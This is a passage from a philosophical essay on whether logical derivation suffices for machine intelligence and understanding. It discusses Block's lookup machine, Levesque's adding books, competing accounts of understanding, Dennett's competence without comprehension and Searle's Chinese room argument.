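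John McCarthy, who had helped to formulate the frame problem in 1969, defended the logicists. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he granted that the soda cup inference includes something besides deduction, but he thought deduction was an essential part of it. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another note from his files, makes a better argument: AI should be concerned with which inferences a machine can usefully carry out by deduction, whether or not people make them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry may just see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. After geometers worked out their axioms, they could also prove it. Conclusions about everyday physics might become provable in the same way, although each earlier success of this kind took many years.

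In one of McCarthy's examples, someone finds the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall with a watch. By the formula s = ½gt², a three-second fall means a height of about 44 metres. A pocket calculator can do this arithmetic, but thinking of dropping the barometer takes intelligence, and McCarthy agreed that selecting the formula takes common sense. He hoped to express common sense in logic too. He wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find something much better that "isn't just logic in disguise", and bet that whoever tried would end up "reintroducing most of logic".

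### Relevance without written rules

Language models learn which information is relevant through training, without hand-written rules. In a transformer, a component called attention updates the network's representation of each token by combining information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more in the context. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the network has to connect "it" with "class" and not with "student". Training adjusts the network until the attention weights it computes lead to good predictions, and the same procedure teaches it which facts usually matter to which questions.

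Much of Dreyfus and McDermott's criticism of hand-written logic has held up. Decades of work on axioms did not give machines a general ability to tell what is relevant, but learning from examples has made them fairly good at it. Dreyfus also seems to have been right that a machine needs something other than more rules to recognise situations.

But the logicists' critics also have to concede that computation can handle relevance to some extent. Fodor thought relevance was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to anything else. Yet a transformer computes its weights by arithmetic that makes no reference to meaning. Irrelevant details can change its answers, but people misjudge relevance too. McCarthy would also have been pleased that networks have learned general procedures for handling variables and syllogisms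 without anyone programming them to do so, although these cover only a limited part of logic.

The success of language models gives only limited support to the claim that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence. A transformer's arithmetic is a formal procedure, but the model didn't acquire its sense of relevance by deriving sentences from other sentences. If anything, the success of these models suggests that a machine needs a sense of relevance first, to pick out what is worth deriving.

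### Block's machine

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine whose answers are always relevant and sensible might still have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. He was attacking a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. That definition equates intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

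His argument goes as follows:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine that stores this list can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types during the hour.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

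Block said that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The same method works for a test of any fixed length.

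Most of the dispute over Ned Block's argument is about whether he was entitled to conclude that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. To show that performance can mislead, he described a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way throughout. Both games are brilliant, but nobody who knew his method would call Jones a genius.

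Block rejected the idea that any machine merely displays the intelligence of its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. When the lookup machine makes a pun, however, some programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block added in a note that a machine of the same design that came about by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent. So his real reason for denying it intelligence is that it only searches a list, not that somebody else supplied the replies.

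The machine is also far too large to build. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity for sensible conversation, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and it doesn't seem to be one.

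Another objection is that the programmers need to know how long the test will last, but nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years either. A defender of the definition may reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died, whereas the machine would reach the end of its list. Block agreed, since this explains the difference by what goes on inside people, which was his conclusion.

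Daniel Dennett suggested a repair based on Newell and Simon's idea about search, that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without a search explosion. This also puts a condition on inner processes, but Block thought it was the wrong one. Human thought may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, and if that is sufficient, some version of the lookup machine might qualify. He also imagined a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. It might involve no search explosion, but Block suspected that it wouldn't be thinking. He admitted that he had no space to argue for this properly, and it is much less obvious than in the case of the lookup machine.

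Block's argument succeeds against the definition he attacked, unless someone is willing to call the list-searcher intelligent. It does not show that machines that derive their answers lack intelligence, because the list-searcher doesn't derive anything. And if nobody can build the list-searcher, it might not give us much reason to doubt that machines we can build are intelligent when they behave intelligently.

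### A book that adds

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque developed that thought with a simpler example. A person who can't add sits in a room. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back each sum using only a book.

Levesque's Book A gives the sum of any list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The reader uses the first number to choose one of ten billion chapters, the second to choose one of ten billion sections in that chapter, and so on through twenty levels, until they reach the printed sum. Someone who uses the book is looking up sums, not adding, even if they have memorised it. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold about 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial table would not help, because one with 10²⁰ sums would have only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance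 of covering a random list.

Book B is about the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of single digits, with ten rows and ten columns, and instructions for using it. For example, here is how the reader adds 7 to 058:

- look up 7 and 8, which gives 15, so write 5 and carry 1;
- look up 1 and 5, which gives 06, so write 6 to the left of the 5 and carry 0;
- look up 0 and 0, which gives 00, so write 0 to the left of the 6.

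The answer is 065. Further instructions apply this procedure to each of the twenty digits in a column, and then to each column from right to left. Levesque says that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the symbols stand for numbers.

He also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries, about the most that anyone could have stored when he wrote. Someone who uses it once to look up a sum isn't adding, but someone who uses it repeatedly to work through a list, keeping track of what to carry, is adding with ten-digit blocks in place of digits. He thinks the difference is that the second method extends easily to lists of any length. A table can be part of a method, like the multiplication tables that children memorise.

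From this he concludes that anyone who gets such sums right must be adding, and that a convincing conversation in Chinese must require knowing Chinese, since conversation is far more complicated. The first conclusion is persuasive, partly because he counts as addition any general method of taking numbers apart and combining the results, however strange. The second is weaker, because ruling out a complete list of conversations leaves many other methods, and there is no agreement on which of them would amount to knowing Chinese. Block himself suggested combining a smaller list with tricks for changing the subject, although these would probably not fool a determined judge in a long conversation.

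Block and Levesque disagree less than they first appear to. Block is right that sensible behaviour is different from intelligence. Levesque is right that, in a universe of limited size, sufficiently varied behaviour is strong evidence of a general method. But we can't infer exactly what the method is from the behaviour.

### An argument from infinity

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues for a similar conclusion without fixing the size of the numbers. A competent Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions about any numbers, and there are infinitely many such questions. A finite book can't list all the answers, so a book that enabled someone to pass for a Chinese speaker would have to contain a method of calculation.

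Block could reply that no judge will live long enough to ask about numbers of unlimited length, so a finite table would be enough for any real test. Choi answers this with a calculation like Levesque's. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The argument from infinity is neater, but this calculation is the more effective objection to Block's machine.

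Choi then turns the contrast between a table and a method into a measure of intelligence:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here C(S) is the length of a full description of the system S, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. A lookup table gets longer with every entry, so its score falls towards zero as it grows. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the single-digit table, and works for numbers of any length. Its score for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which increases without limit as n grows. Choi says a system knows a subject when a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of independent outputs, and counts both human brains and language models as examples.

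This is a good way to tell a general method from a table, but it doesn't seem to measure intelligence. A program that copies whatever someone types has a short, fixed description and an unlimited number of outputs, and one output is no help in predicting another. It is much shorter than the multiplication program, so it should even get a higher score. Choi could correctly say that it knows how to copy, but copying is not a sign of intelligence.

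### Why language models are not lookup tables

Millière and Buckner argue that a language model is not literally a version of Block's machine, even though it learns from an enormous amount of text and memorises some passages word for word. They point out that there is a limit to how much a model can memorise, and that models also produce text that doesn't occur anywhere in their training data. By Choi's figures, a model with 10¹² adjustable weights would cover only one in 10³⁸⁸ of the possible 100-word strings, even if it somehow stored a different string in each weight.

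So language models must have methods of some kind, but these may not be very general. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems similar to those in their training data by combining what worked there, but are unreliable on problems that are really different. In support, sceptics cite cases in which a small change in the wording of a task made a model fail.

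Levesque's argument can't settle this dispute, because interpolation takes far less memory than a complete table. Interpolation is also a matter of degree, and people, like models, are better at familiar problems. To find out how general a model's method is, researchers have to vary the problems in ways the training data can't have covered, or look inside the model.

### Three definitions of intelligence

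Whether a machine with a general method is intelligent depends partly on what intelligence is. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each possible way of acting, π, a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

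The score depends only on what an agent does. Block argued that programmers could in principle extend his machine to a robot with a stored response to everything a person might see or hear. Until its list ran out, the robot would earn the same rewards as the person it copied, so this definition gives no reason to call it less intelligent. A theorem prover would score badly, because in most environments an agent has to find out what its actions do and act on what it learns, and deriving consequences from given premises is only part of that.

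François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because programmers can build it in or produce it with enough training data. Block's machine is highly skilled but has no intelligence by this definition, because it never acquires new skills. Language models do acquire skills, but Millière and Buckner note that they are trained on vastly more words than any child encounters, which counts against their efficiency. A theorem prover with fixed rules and heuristics would rate as having little intelligence, however difficult the theorems it proved.

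Block thought intelligence required a certain kind of inner process, but he said little about what kind. He thought only that it couldn't be as elementary as searching a list and needed some "richness", which might have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. The Logic Theorist had a little of this richness, since it searched selectively and used theorems it had already proved to prove new ones. Block didn't think the process had to resemble human thought. If we met Martians who talked, traded and wrote scientific papers as we do, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

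## What understanding is

A Martian who wrote good scientific papers about gravity would presumably understand gravity, but it is hard to say what that understanding involves beyond the ability to write the papers. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, starts from an idea common among philosophers, that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. Someone who understands gravity connects falling apples with tides and the orbits of planets. Understanding comes in degrees, since a person can see more or fewer connections. Philosophers disagree mostly about what "seeing" a connection is.

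### Knowledge, derivation and the feeling of insight

A child who has heard that faulty wiring burned her house down knows why it burned down. But if she has no idea how a wire could start a fire, most philosophers would say she doesn't understand why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives a similar example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows the cause, but will probably keep asking questions until she sees how the pull produces the tides.

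The gap between knowledge and understanding isn't always this wide. A person who explains being late with the word "traffic" seems to pass on understanding as easily as knowledge, because the listener already knows how traffic delays people, whereas the child knows nothing about wiring.

Being able to produce a derivation isn't the same as understanding either. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a graduate student who memorised a whole proof that a system of logic is sound so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost.

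A machine that finds its own derivations does better than this student. Imagine a perfect deriver, which takes any first-order premises and eventually finds a derivation of any statement that follows from them. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) offers a formal way to describe what it might lack. Standard logics of knowledge treat everyone as knowing every tautology, meaning every statement that is true by its logical form alone. Wei adds a separate notion of understanding why, which requires an explanation, and a person can lack an explanation even of a tautology. A few very simple tautologies, such as "if A and B, then A", count as self-evident. An explanation of "if A then B" and an explanation of "A" combine into an explanation of "B".

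If the perfect deriver starts from self-evident tautologies and uses modus ponens, this rule for combining explanations gives it an explanation of everything it derives. But the rule only guarantees that a combined explanation is as good as its weaker part, and self-evident tautologies provide only "minimal" understanding, the lowest of Wei's levels. The next level, everyday understanding, is meant to require a further explanation of why the first one works, which a machine could lack no matter how many theorems it derived.

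The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, pointed out that a bad explanation can remove puzzlement as well as a good one can, and conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets lift, or how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, when they are badly wrong.

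### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare the main accounts of understanding by applying them to two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations: how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance with Newton's formula

d = ½gt²

where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second near the ground. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real objects in the table.

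Two imaginary scientists accept all these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because she thinks getting the answers right is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because of what is inside it, since he thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding. Running the test again won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what understanding is.

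It may also be about what is being understood. Chen and colleagues recommend phrasing every such question as "Does S understand T?" and specifying both S and T. LOOK-UP has a reasonable claim to understand the particular falls recorded in the table, but almost none to understand gravity. In "Do language models understand logic?", S could be all networks of a certain design, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or a model and the person prompting it together. A language model working with Lean to write proofs is a different S from the same model alone, and might understand more.

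How much understanding is enough also depends on the occasion. Wei notes that a child who says the sun's gravity keeps the earth going around it understands why the earth orbits the sun well enough for a classroom, but not for a university seminar.

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. In one, understanding is having the right internal model, and in the other, the right abilities. Philosophers in either family can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

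### Understanding as an internal model

Dr Decode thinks understanding depends on what is inside a system. EQUATION contains the relationship between time and distance: if an object falls for twice as long, it falls four times as far. LOOK-UP's entries roughly fit this pattern, but nothing in the program represents it. So EQUATION understands falling objects better, whatever the two programs score.

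On this view, one model is deeper than another if its principles are more basic. Newton's laws of motion and gravity are deeper than Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's but not the other way round.

That seems to favour the perfect deriver, which can derive Kepler's laws and much more from Newton's. But a model of the planets has to be about the planets, and the deriver's strings may be about nothing, like Hofstadter's hyphens. The deriver does better if T is the formal system itself, since the deriver contains all the system's axioms and rules. Even then, a logician's model would also include facts about the whole system, such as its soundness.

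A model is also worth little if it doesn't affect what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravity if she regularly misapplies it, even if a brain scan showed that her brain encoded the law correctly.

### Understanding as an ability

If understanding is an ability, and the test measures that ability, LOOK-UP understands better than EQUATION, by 83 to 76. Few researchers would accept this, because they usually want to know how a system copes with cases it hasn't met. If asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION answers 30.6 metres, which is about right for a heavy object, while LOOK-UP has no answer because its table covers only whole seconds. An ability-based account can therefore favour either program, depending on which ability matters. Even EQUATION's ability has limits, since its answer would be badly wrong for a feather.

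The philosopher James Woodward suggested that the important ability is answering "What if things had been different?" questions. What if the object had fallen on the moon, where g is about 1.6? With that value, EQUATION gives a fall of about 5 metres in 2.5 seconds. What if the air had been thicker? EQUATION can't answer this because it has no term for air. LOOK-UP can't answer either question.

A perfect deriver can answer many questions like these if someone changes a premise and lets it work out the consequences. In the everyday world, it would also need to know what else the change affects, which is the frame problem again. Mathematics raises a different difficulty, because understanding why a theorem needs a certain condition requires seeing that the theorem would fail without it. If the theorem no longer follows without the condition, there is no derivation to find, and a machine that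 only searches for derivations may search forever.

Alison Hills proposed a more detailed list in 2016. Suppose that q is the reason why p is true. Someone who understands why p is true can, in the right circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why p is true;
- explain why p is true in their own words;
- conclude p from q;
- conclude something similar to p from something similar to q;
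- give q as the explanation when told that p is true;
- give the right explanation of something similar to p.

Hills describes this as having cognitive control over the connection between p and q. In one of her examples, a person can accept on someone else's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how the two are related. To understand why it is right, the person has to be able to reason with the connection, for instance by working out whether she also owes help to people who are only slightly needy.

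The perfect deriver would be excellent at drawing conclusions from reasons. It could also check another person's explanation step by step if someone translated it into the formal language, though checking an explanation may be less than following it. It would have more trouble giving explanations, because logic doesn't distinguish derivations that explain something from those that don't. The deriver can work out how long a barometer takes to fall from a roof if it has the roof's height, and it can work out the height just as validly from the time. The height explains why the fall takes three seconds, but the time doesn't explain why the roof is 44 metres high.

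This is a standard objection to Hempel, who thought that we explain an event by showing that a description of it follows, with certainty or high probability, from laws and earlier conditions. If he had been right, a system that made such derivations perfectly would have come very close to understanding why things happen.

Some philosophers doubt that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan pointed out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to tell if it changes. Her point is a good reason not to regard the abilities on Hills's list as mysterious, but they are no less demanding, and the child with the burned house still lacks most of them.

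### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's account of understanding combines models and abilities. He thinks that understanding something consists in having a small representation of it and being able to generate the details from that representation. He compares the student who memorised the soundness proof with an experienced logician, who probably couldn't recite it. The logician remembers the rules of the system and the plan of the proof, which is to show that derivations of each length are sound if all shorter ones are, and she can work out the rest when she needs it.

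To make "small" more exact, he borrows a measure from statistics, the minimum description length:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a hypothesis H about the pattern in some data D, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover D exactly from H. For a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, the hypothesis "start with 0 and alternate" takes a few words and needs nothing added. For a random string of digits, no hypothesis helps much, and one has to store nearly all of the string.

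By this measure, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more information of a useful kind from a shorter, accurate description. EQUATION does well because its one line covers every possible time, while LOOK-UP needs another entry for each. But the formula reproduces the table exactly only if one also stores a correction for air resistance for each entry. Wilkenfeld discusses a similar case with 22 data points, where a complicated curve that fits them all can take less space than a simple curve with 22 corrections. He accepts that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of those 22 points alone, but the simple one is a better guide to new data and so to the world in general.

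A perfect deriver compresses extremely well, since a few axioms and rules generate an unlimited number of theorems. One way Wilkenfeld can deny that it understands the theorems is to restrict his account to people. A computer may encode a proof as a pattern of symbols, he says, but hardly any person could, and he is interested in understanding "as it exists within people". Much like Boghossian's exclusion of machines from inference, this restriction defines Wilkenfeld's subject but gives no reason to think that machines lack anything important.

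His other, better reason is that the information a person can generate must include some about which information is relevant. The experienced logician knows which steps of the soundness proof are important and which are routine, but nothing in the deriver's axioms and rules distinguishes them. If A is a theorem, so is "A or the moon is cheese", and the rules don't mark it as any less relevant.

De Regt emphasised the related skill of predicting roughly what will happen without calculating it exactly. A scientist whose computer freezes still understands her subject, partly because she knows what kind of result to expect. Someone who knows only how to start the program doesn't understand much, even if its results are perfect. A perfect deriver also gives exact results, but its design doesn't require it to know roughly what to expect.

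### The right causal history

Some philosophers think a model or an ability isn't enough for understanding unless it came about in the right way. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels certain pictures "class 949". The label refers to strawberries, if it refers to anything, because the people who prepared the training pictures were labelling strawberries. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex by talking to her. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we think the therapist understands only the first Alex, the reason must be its history, because its internal state fits both equally well.

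LOOK-UP may have an advantage here because its entries, if they are real measurements, connect it directly with particular objects that fell through air, though with little else. Chen and colleagues didn't specify where EQUATION got its formula, so EQUATION is harder to judge. The formula probably comes from someone's measurements, and it applies to far more cases than LOOK-UP's entries do.

Philosophers also disagree about whether human understanding depends on how it was acquired. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a dyslexic reader whose history book is full of errors about the Comanche, a Native American people. By extraordinary luck, his misreadings turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thought that this reader could understand the subject because the facts fit together properly in his mind. Pritchard disagreed because he thought that an accurate grasp has to come from a reliable source.

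The perfect deriver has hardly any history with its subject, since somebody gave it the axioms. That would be a serious defect if the subject were strawberries, but it matters less if the subject is arithmetic. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody learns about them by direct contact. A person's history with numbers is mainly counting things and learning from other people.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

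In a debate with the philosopher Emanuele Severino, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose said that intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires understanding, and that understanding requires awareness. If so, no unconscious machine can be intelligent, however well it reasons. Penrose's claim is about how people use these words, and he admitted that he didn't know what they meant. Searle also connected understanding with consciousness in his Chinese room argument.

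Someone can know that the sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers take such cases to show that the conscious experience of imagining is essential to understanding, or at least to one kind of it. The philosopher Stephen Turner gave the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," which she could say even if the girl could define the word.

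Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, argued in 2026 that experience isn't necessary. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Meaning has a structure, made up of relations between concepts, that exists whether or not anyone is experiencing it.
2. A system can respond to this structure without being conscious. A language model can translate an unpublished poem, for example, although it has no stored translation to copy.
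3. To respond to the structure of meaning in a flexible and coherent way is to understand.
4. Therefore a system can understand without being conscious.

The argument for the first step uses the mathematical concept of a group. Évariste Galois introduced it in the nineteenth century, and his definition had many consequences that nobody had thought of. This makes it plausible that meaning has a structure of its own, but not that anything unconscious understands it, because a definition in a closed book has the same consequences even though the book understands nothing.

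Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi compare understanding with dancing, which people often do well while hardly aware of their movements, and which a robot can do with no awareness at all. The comparison helps only if understanding is an ability, as dancing is, and Penrose would deny that. They also say we shouldn't describe a system as merely simulating understanding if it reproduces all the behaviour that goes with understanding. Block's list of stored conversations is a counterexample, unless they add a requirement about how the system works inside. They seem to want one, since they think a system must have a model of how concepts are related.

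They also discuss Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. They say that when she first sees red, she gains a new way of experiencing what she already understood, but no additional meaning. Yet they allow in a footnote that perception sorts colours into meaningful categories, so Mary also gains "a certain meaningful content". This comes close to conceding that experience contributes to a person's understanding of some subjects.

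Whether understanding requires feeling probably depends on what is being understood. A machine without feelings would plausibly miss something about grief, but a person's understanding of why there are infinitely many primes is much less likely to depend on what that understanding feels like. Chen and colleagues suggest that even with grief or love, experience may be only how people acquire the right internal model, and that the understanding may consist of the model itself.

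De Regt's point about the feeling of insight doesn't settle whether understanding requires consciousness, because a person can lack that feeling and still be conscious. Comparing LOOK-UP and EQUATION doesn't settle it either, because presumably neither program is conscious. If understanding requires consciousness, neither understands anything, and the difference between them doesn't matter. The perfect deriver would also lack understanding unless it were conscious, and there is no accepted test for that.

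### Competence without comprehension

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Daniel Dennett argued that evolution and computers both show that competence can come before understanding. He thought people have this relationship backwards, as when we send children to school to understand things so that they can then do them. Natural selection produced wings and eyes without understanding anything. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did long calculations by hand and had to know some mathematics. Turing broke their work into ever simpler steps until none of them required any understanding. For example, a person might have trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, but a machine could compare them one digit at a time.

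Dennett called the ability to do something without understanding it "competence without comprehension". He thought comprehension is built out of competences that individually involve none. A computer's processor, for example, "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when instructed to. Engineers can combine such parts into more capable ones, and combine those in turn, until some of the resulting abilities deserve to count as comprehension. Dennett did not conclude that comprehension is an illusion or that machines can't have it. Philosophy Now's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett* quotes his later summary, that comprehension "arises ultimately out of uncomprehending competences compounded over time".

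If Dennett was right, there is no exact point at which real understanding begins. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett said that he sorta understood E = mc². In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) gave the rat as an intermediate case. A rat that falls ill once after eating something with a distinctive smell may avoid that smell from then on. It behaves as if it had updated a model of which foods are dangerous, but experimenters can easily trick it because it relies so heavily on the smell. Dennett regarded this as a crude substitute for a model with more comprehension.

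Dennett thought that language works in a similar way. In his view, children start using words before they understand them, gradually notice that they are using them, and adjust what they mean to fit what other people mean, mostly without realising it. On this account, understanding develops through using words, although people usually assume it must come first.

Penrose and Searle would reply that no number of uncomprehending parts adds up to comprehension. Dennett's best answer is that brains consist of cells that understand nothing, so at least some combinations of such parts must understand. This refutes the general principle, but it doesn't show that a computer's parts can produce understanding, since something about living cells might matter.

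Dennett's view only partly supports the claim that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence. It allows a machine made entirely of formal steps to understand, but whether the machine does depends on which competences those steps produce together. A machine that derives perfectly has one competence. The people we credit with understanding mathematics can also choose problems, guess answers, draw diagrams, notice when a result looks wrong and explain results to a student. Dennett gave no reason to think that more skill at derivation would produce any of these abilities.

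## The Chinese room argument and its replies

Even a machine with all these abilities might understand nothing. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the Chinese room to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Philosophers and AI researchers have been replying ever since, and in most of their replies they agree with him that the man in the room understands no Chinese.

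### A program that answered questions about restaurants

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

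Searle distinguished two attitudes to such programs. "Weak AI" treats them as tools for studying the mind, and he had no objection to that. "Strong AI" holds that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He added in a note that he wasn't attributing these claims to Schank. He also said the details of Schank's program didn't matter because his argument applied to any program.

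To test strong AI, Searle imagined what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says minds work. In his thought experiment, he can't read Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that they call the batches "a script," "a story" and "questions," the rules "a program," and the symbols he sends back "answers." In time, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

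The man in the room also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and he has no idea what any of the Chinese symbols refer to.

Searle thought it obvious that he would understand none of the Chinese stories. He argued that a computer running the same program "has nothing more than I have", so it understands none of them either. And if the program can run without understanding, he argued, it can't fully explain how people understand. He admitted he hadn't proved that symbol processing plays no part in understanding English, but said nobody had given a reason to think it does. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he said the computer's understanding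 is zero, like an adding machine's.

Similar stories predate Searle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces them back to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a person who plays chess by following written instructions and needn't know what chess is. "The Game", a 1961 Soviet story by the physicist Anatoly Dneprov, is even closer to Searle's. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for hours. In the translation in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018), their professor tells them the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none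 of them knows, into Russian. He concludes that machines can't think.

### Two versions of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a narrow argument about understanding Chinese from a broad one about minds in general. The narrow argument goes roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
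2. I could run any program without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle set out the broad argument in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

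In 1990 Searle added the premise that brains cause minds. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, he inferred that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and that it couldn't get them just by running a program.

The example of the man in the room supports the narrow argument's premise that someone could run any program without understanding Chinese. In the broad argument, it is also supposed to show that syntax isn't enough for semantics. The main replies dispute different steps in these arguments.

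| Reply | What it disputes | Does it grant that the man understands no Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | That the man is what runs the program | Yes |
| Virtual mind | That any understanding must belong to whatever runs the program | Yes |
| Robot | That a result about a closed room also applies to a computer with a body | Yes |
| Brain simulator | That what is true of Schank's program is true of every program | Yes |
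| Other minds | That we may deny understanding to something that behaves as people do | It takes no position |
| Intuition | That we can trust our sense of what does and doesn't understand | Some versions do |

The most convincing part of Searle's story is that he, as the man in the room, wouldn't understand Chinese, but some critics already agree with this. To answer them, he has to show that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.

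### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, is what understands Chinese. One of Dneprov's characters makes the same objection. He says that the students acted like single neurons, and nobody thinks that a single neuron has thoughts. The objector sits down after the professor asks whether the air in the stadium was then full of "machine superthoughts", but the question only makes his view sound silly and doesn't refute it.

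Searle found the idea that the whole system understands Chinese silly. If a person doesn't understand Chinese, he thought, it's hard to see how that person together with some bits of paper could. But he also had a better answer. He imagined the man memorising the rulebook and all the symbols, doing the work in his head, and leaving the room. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

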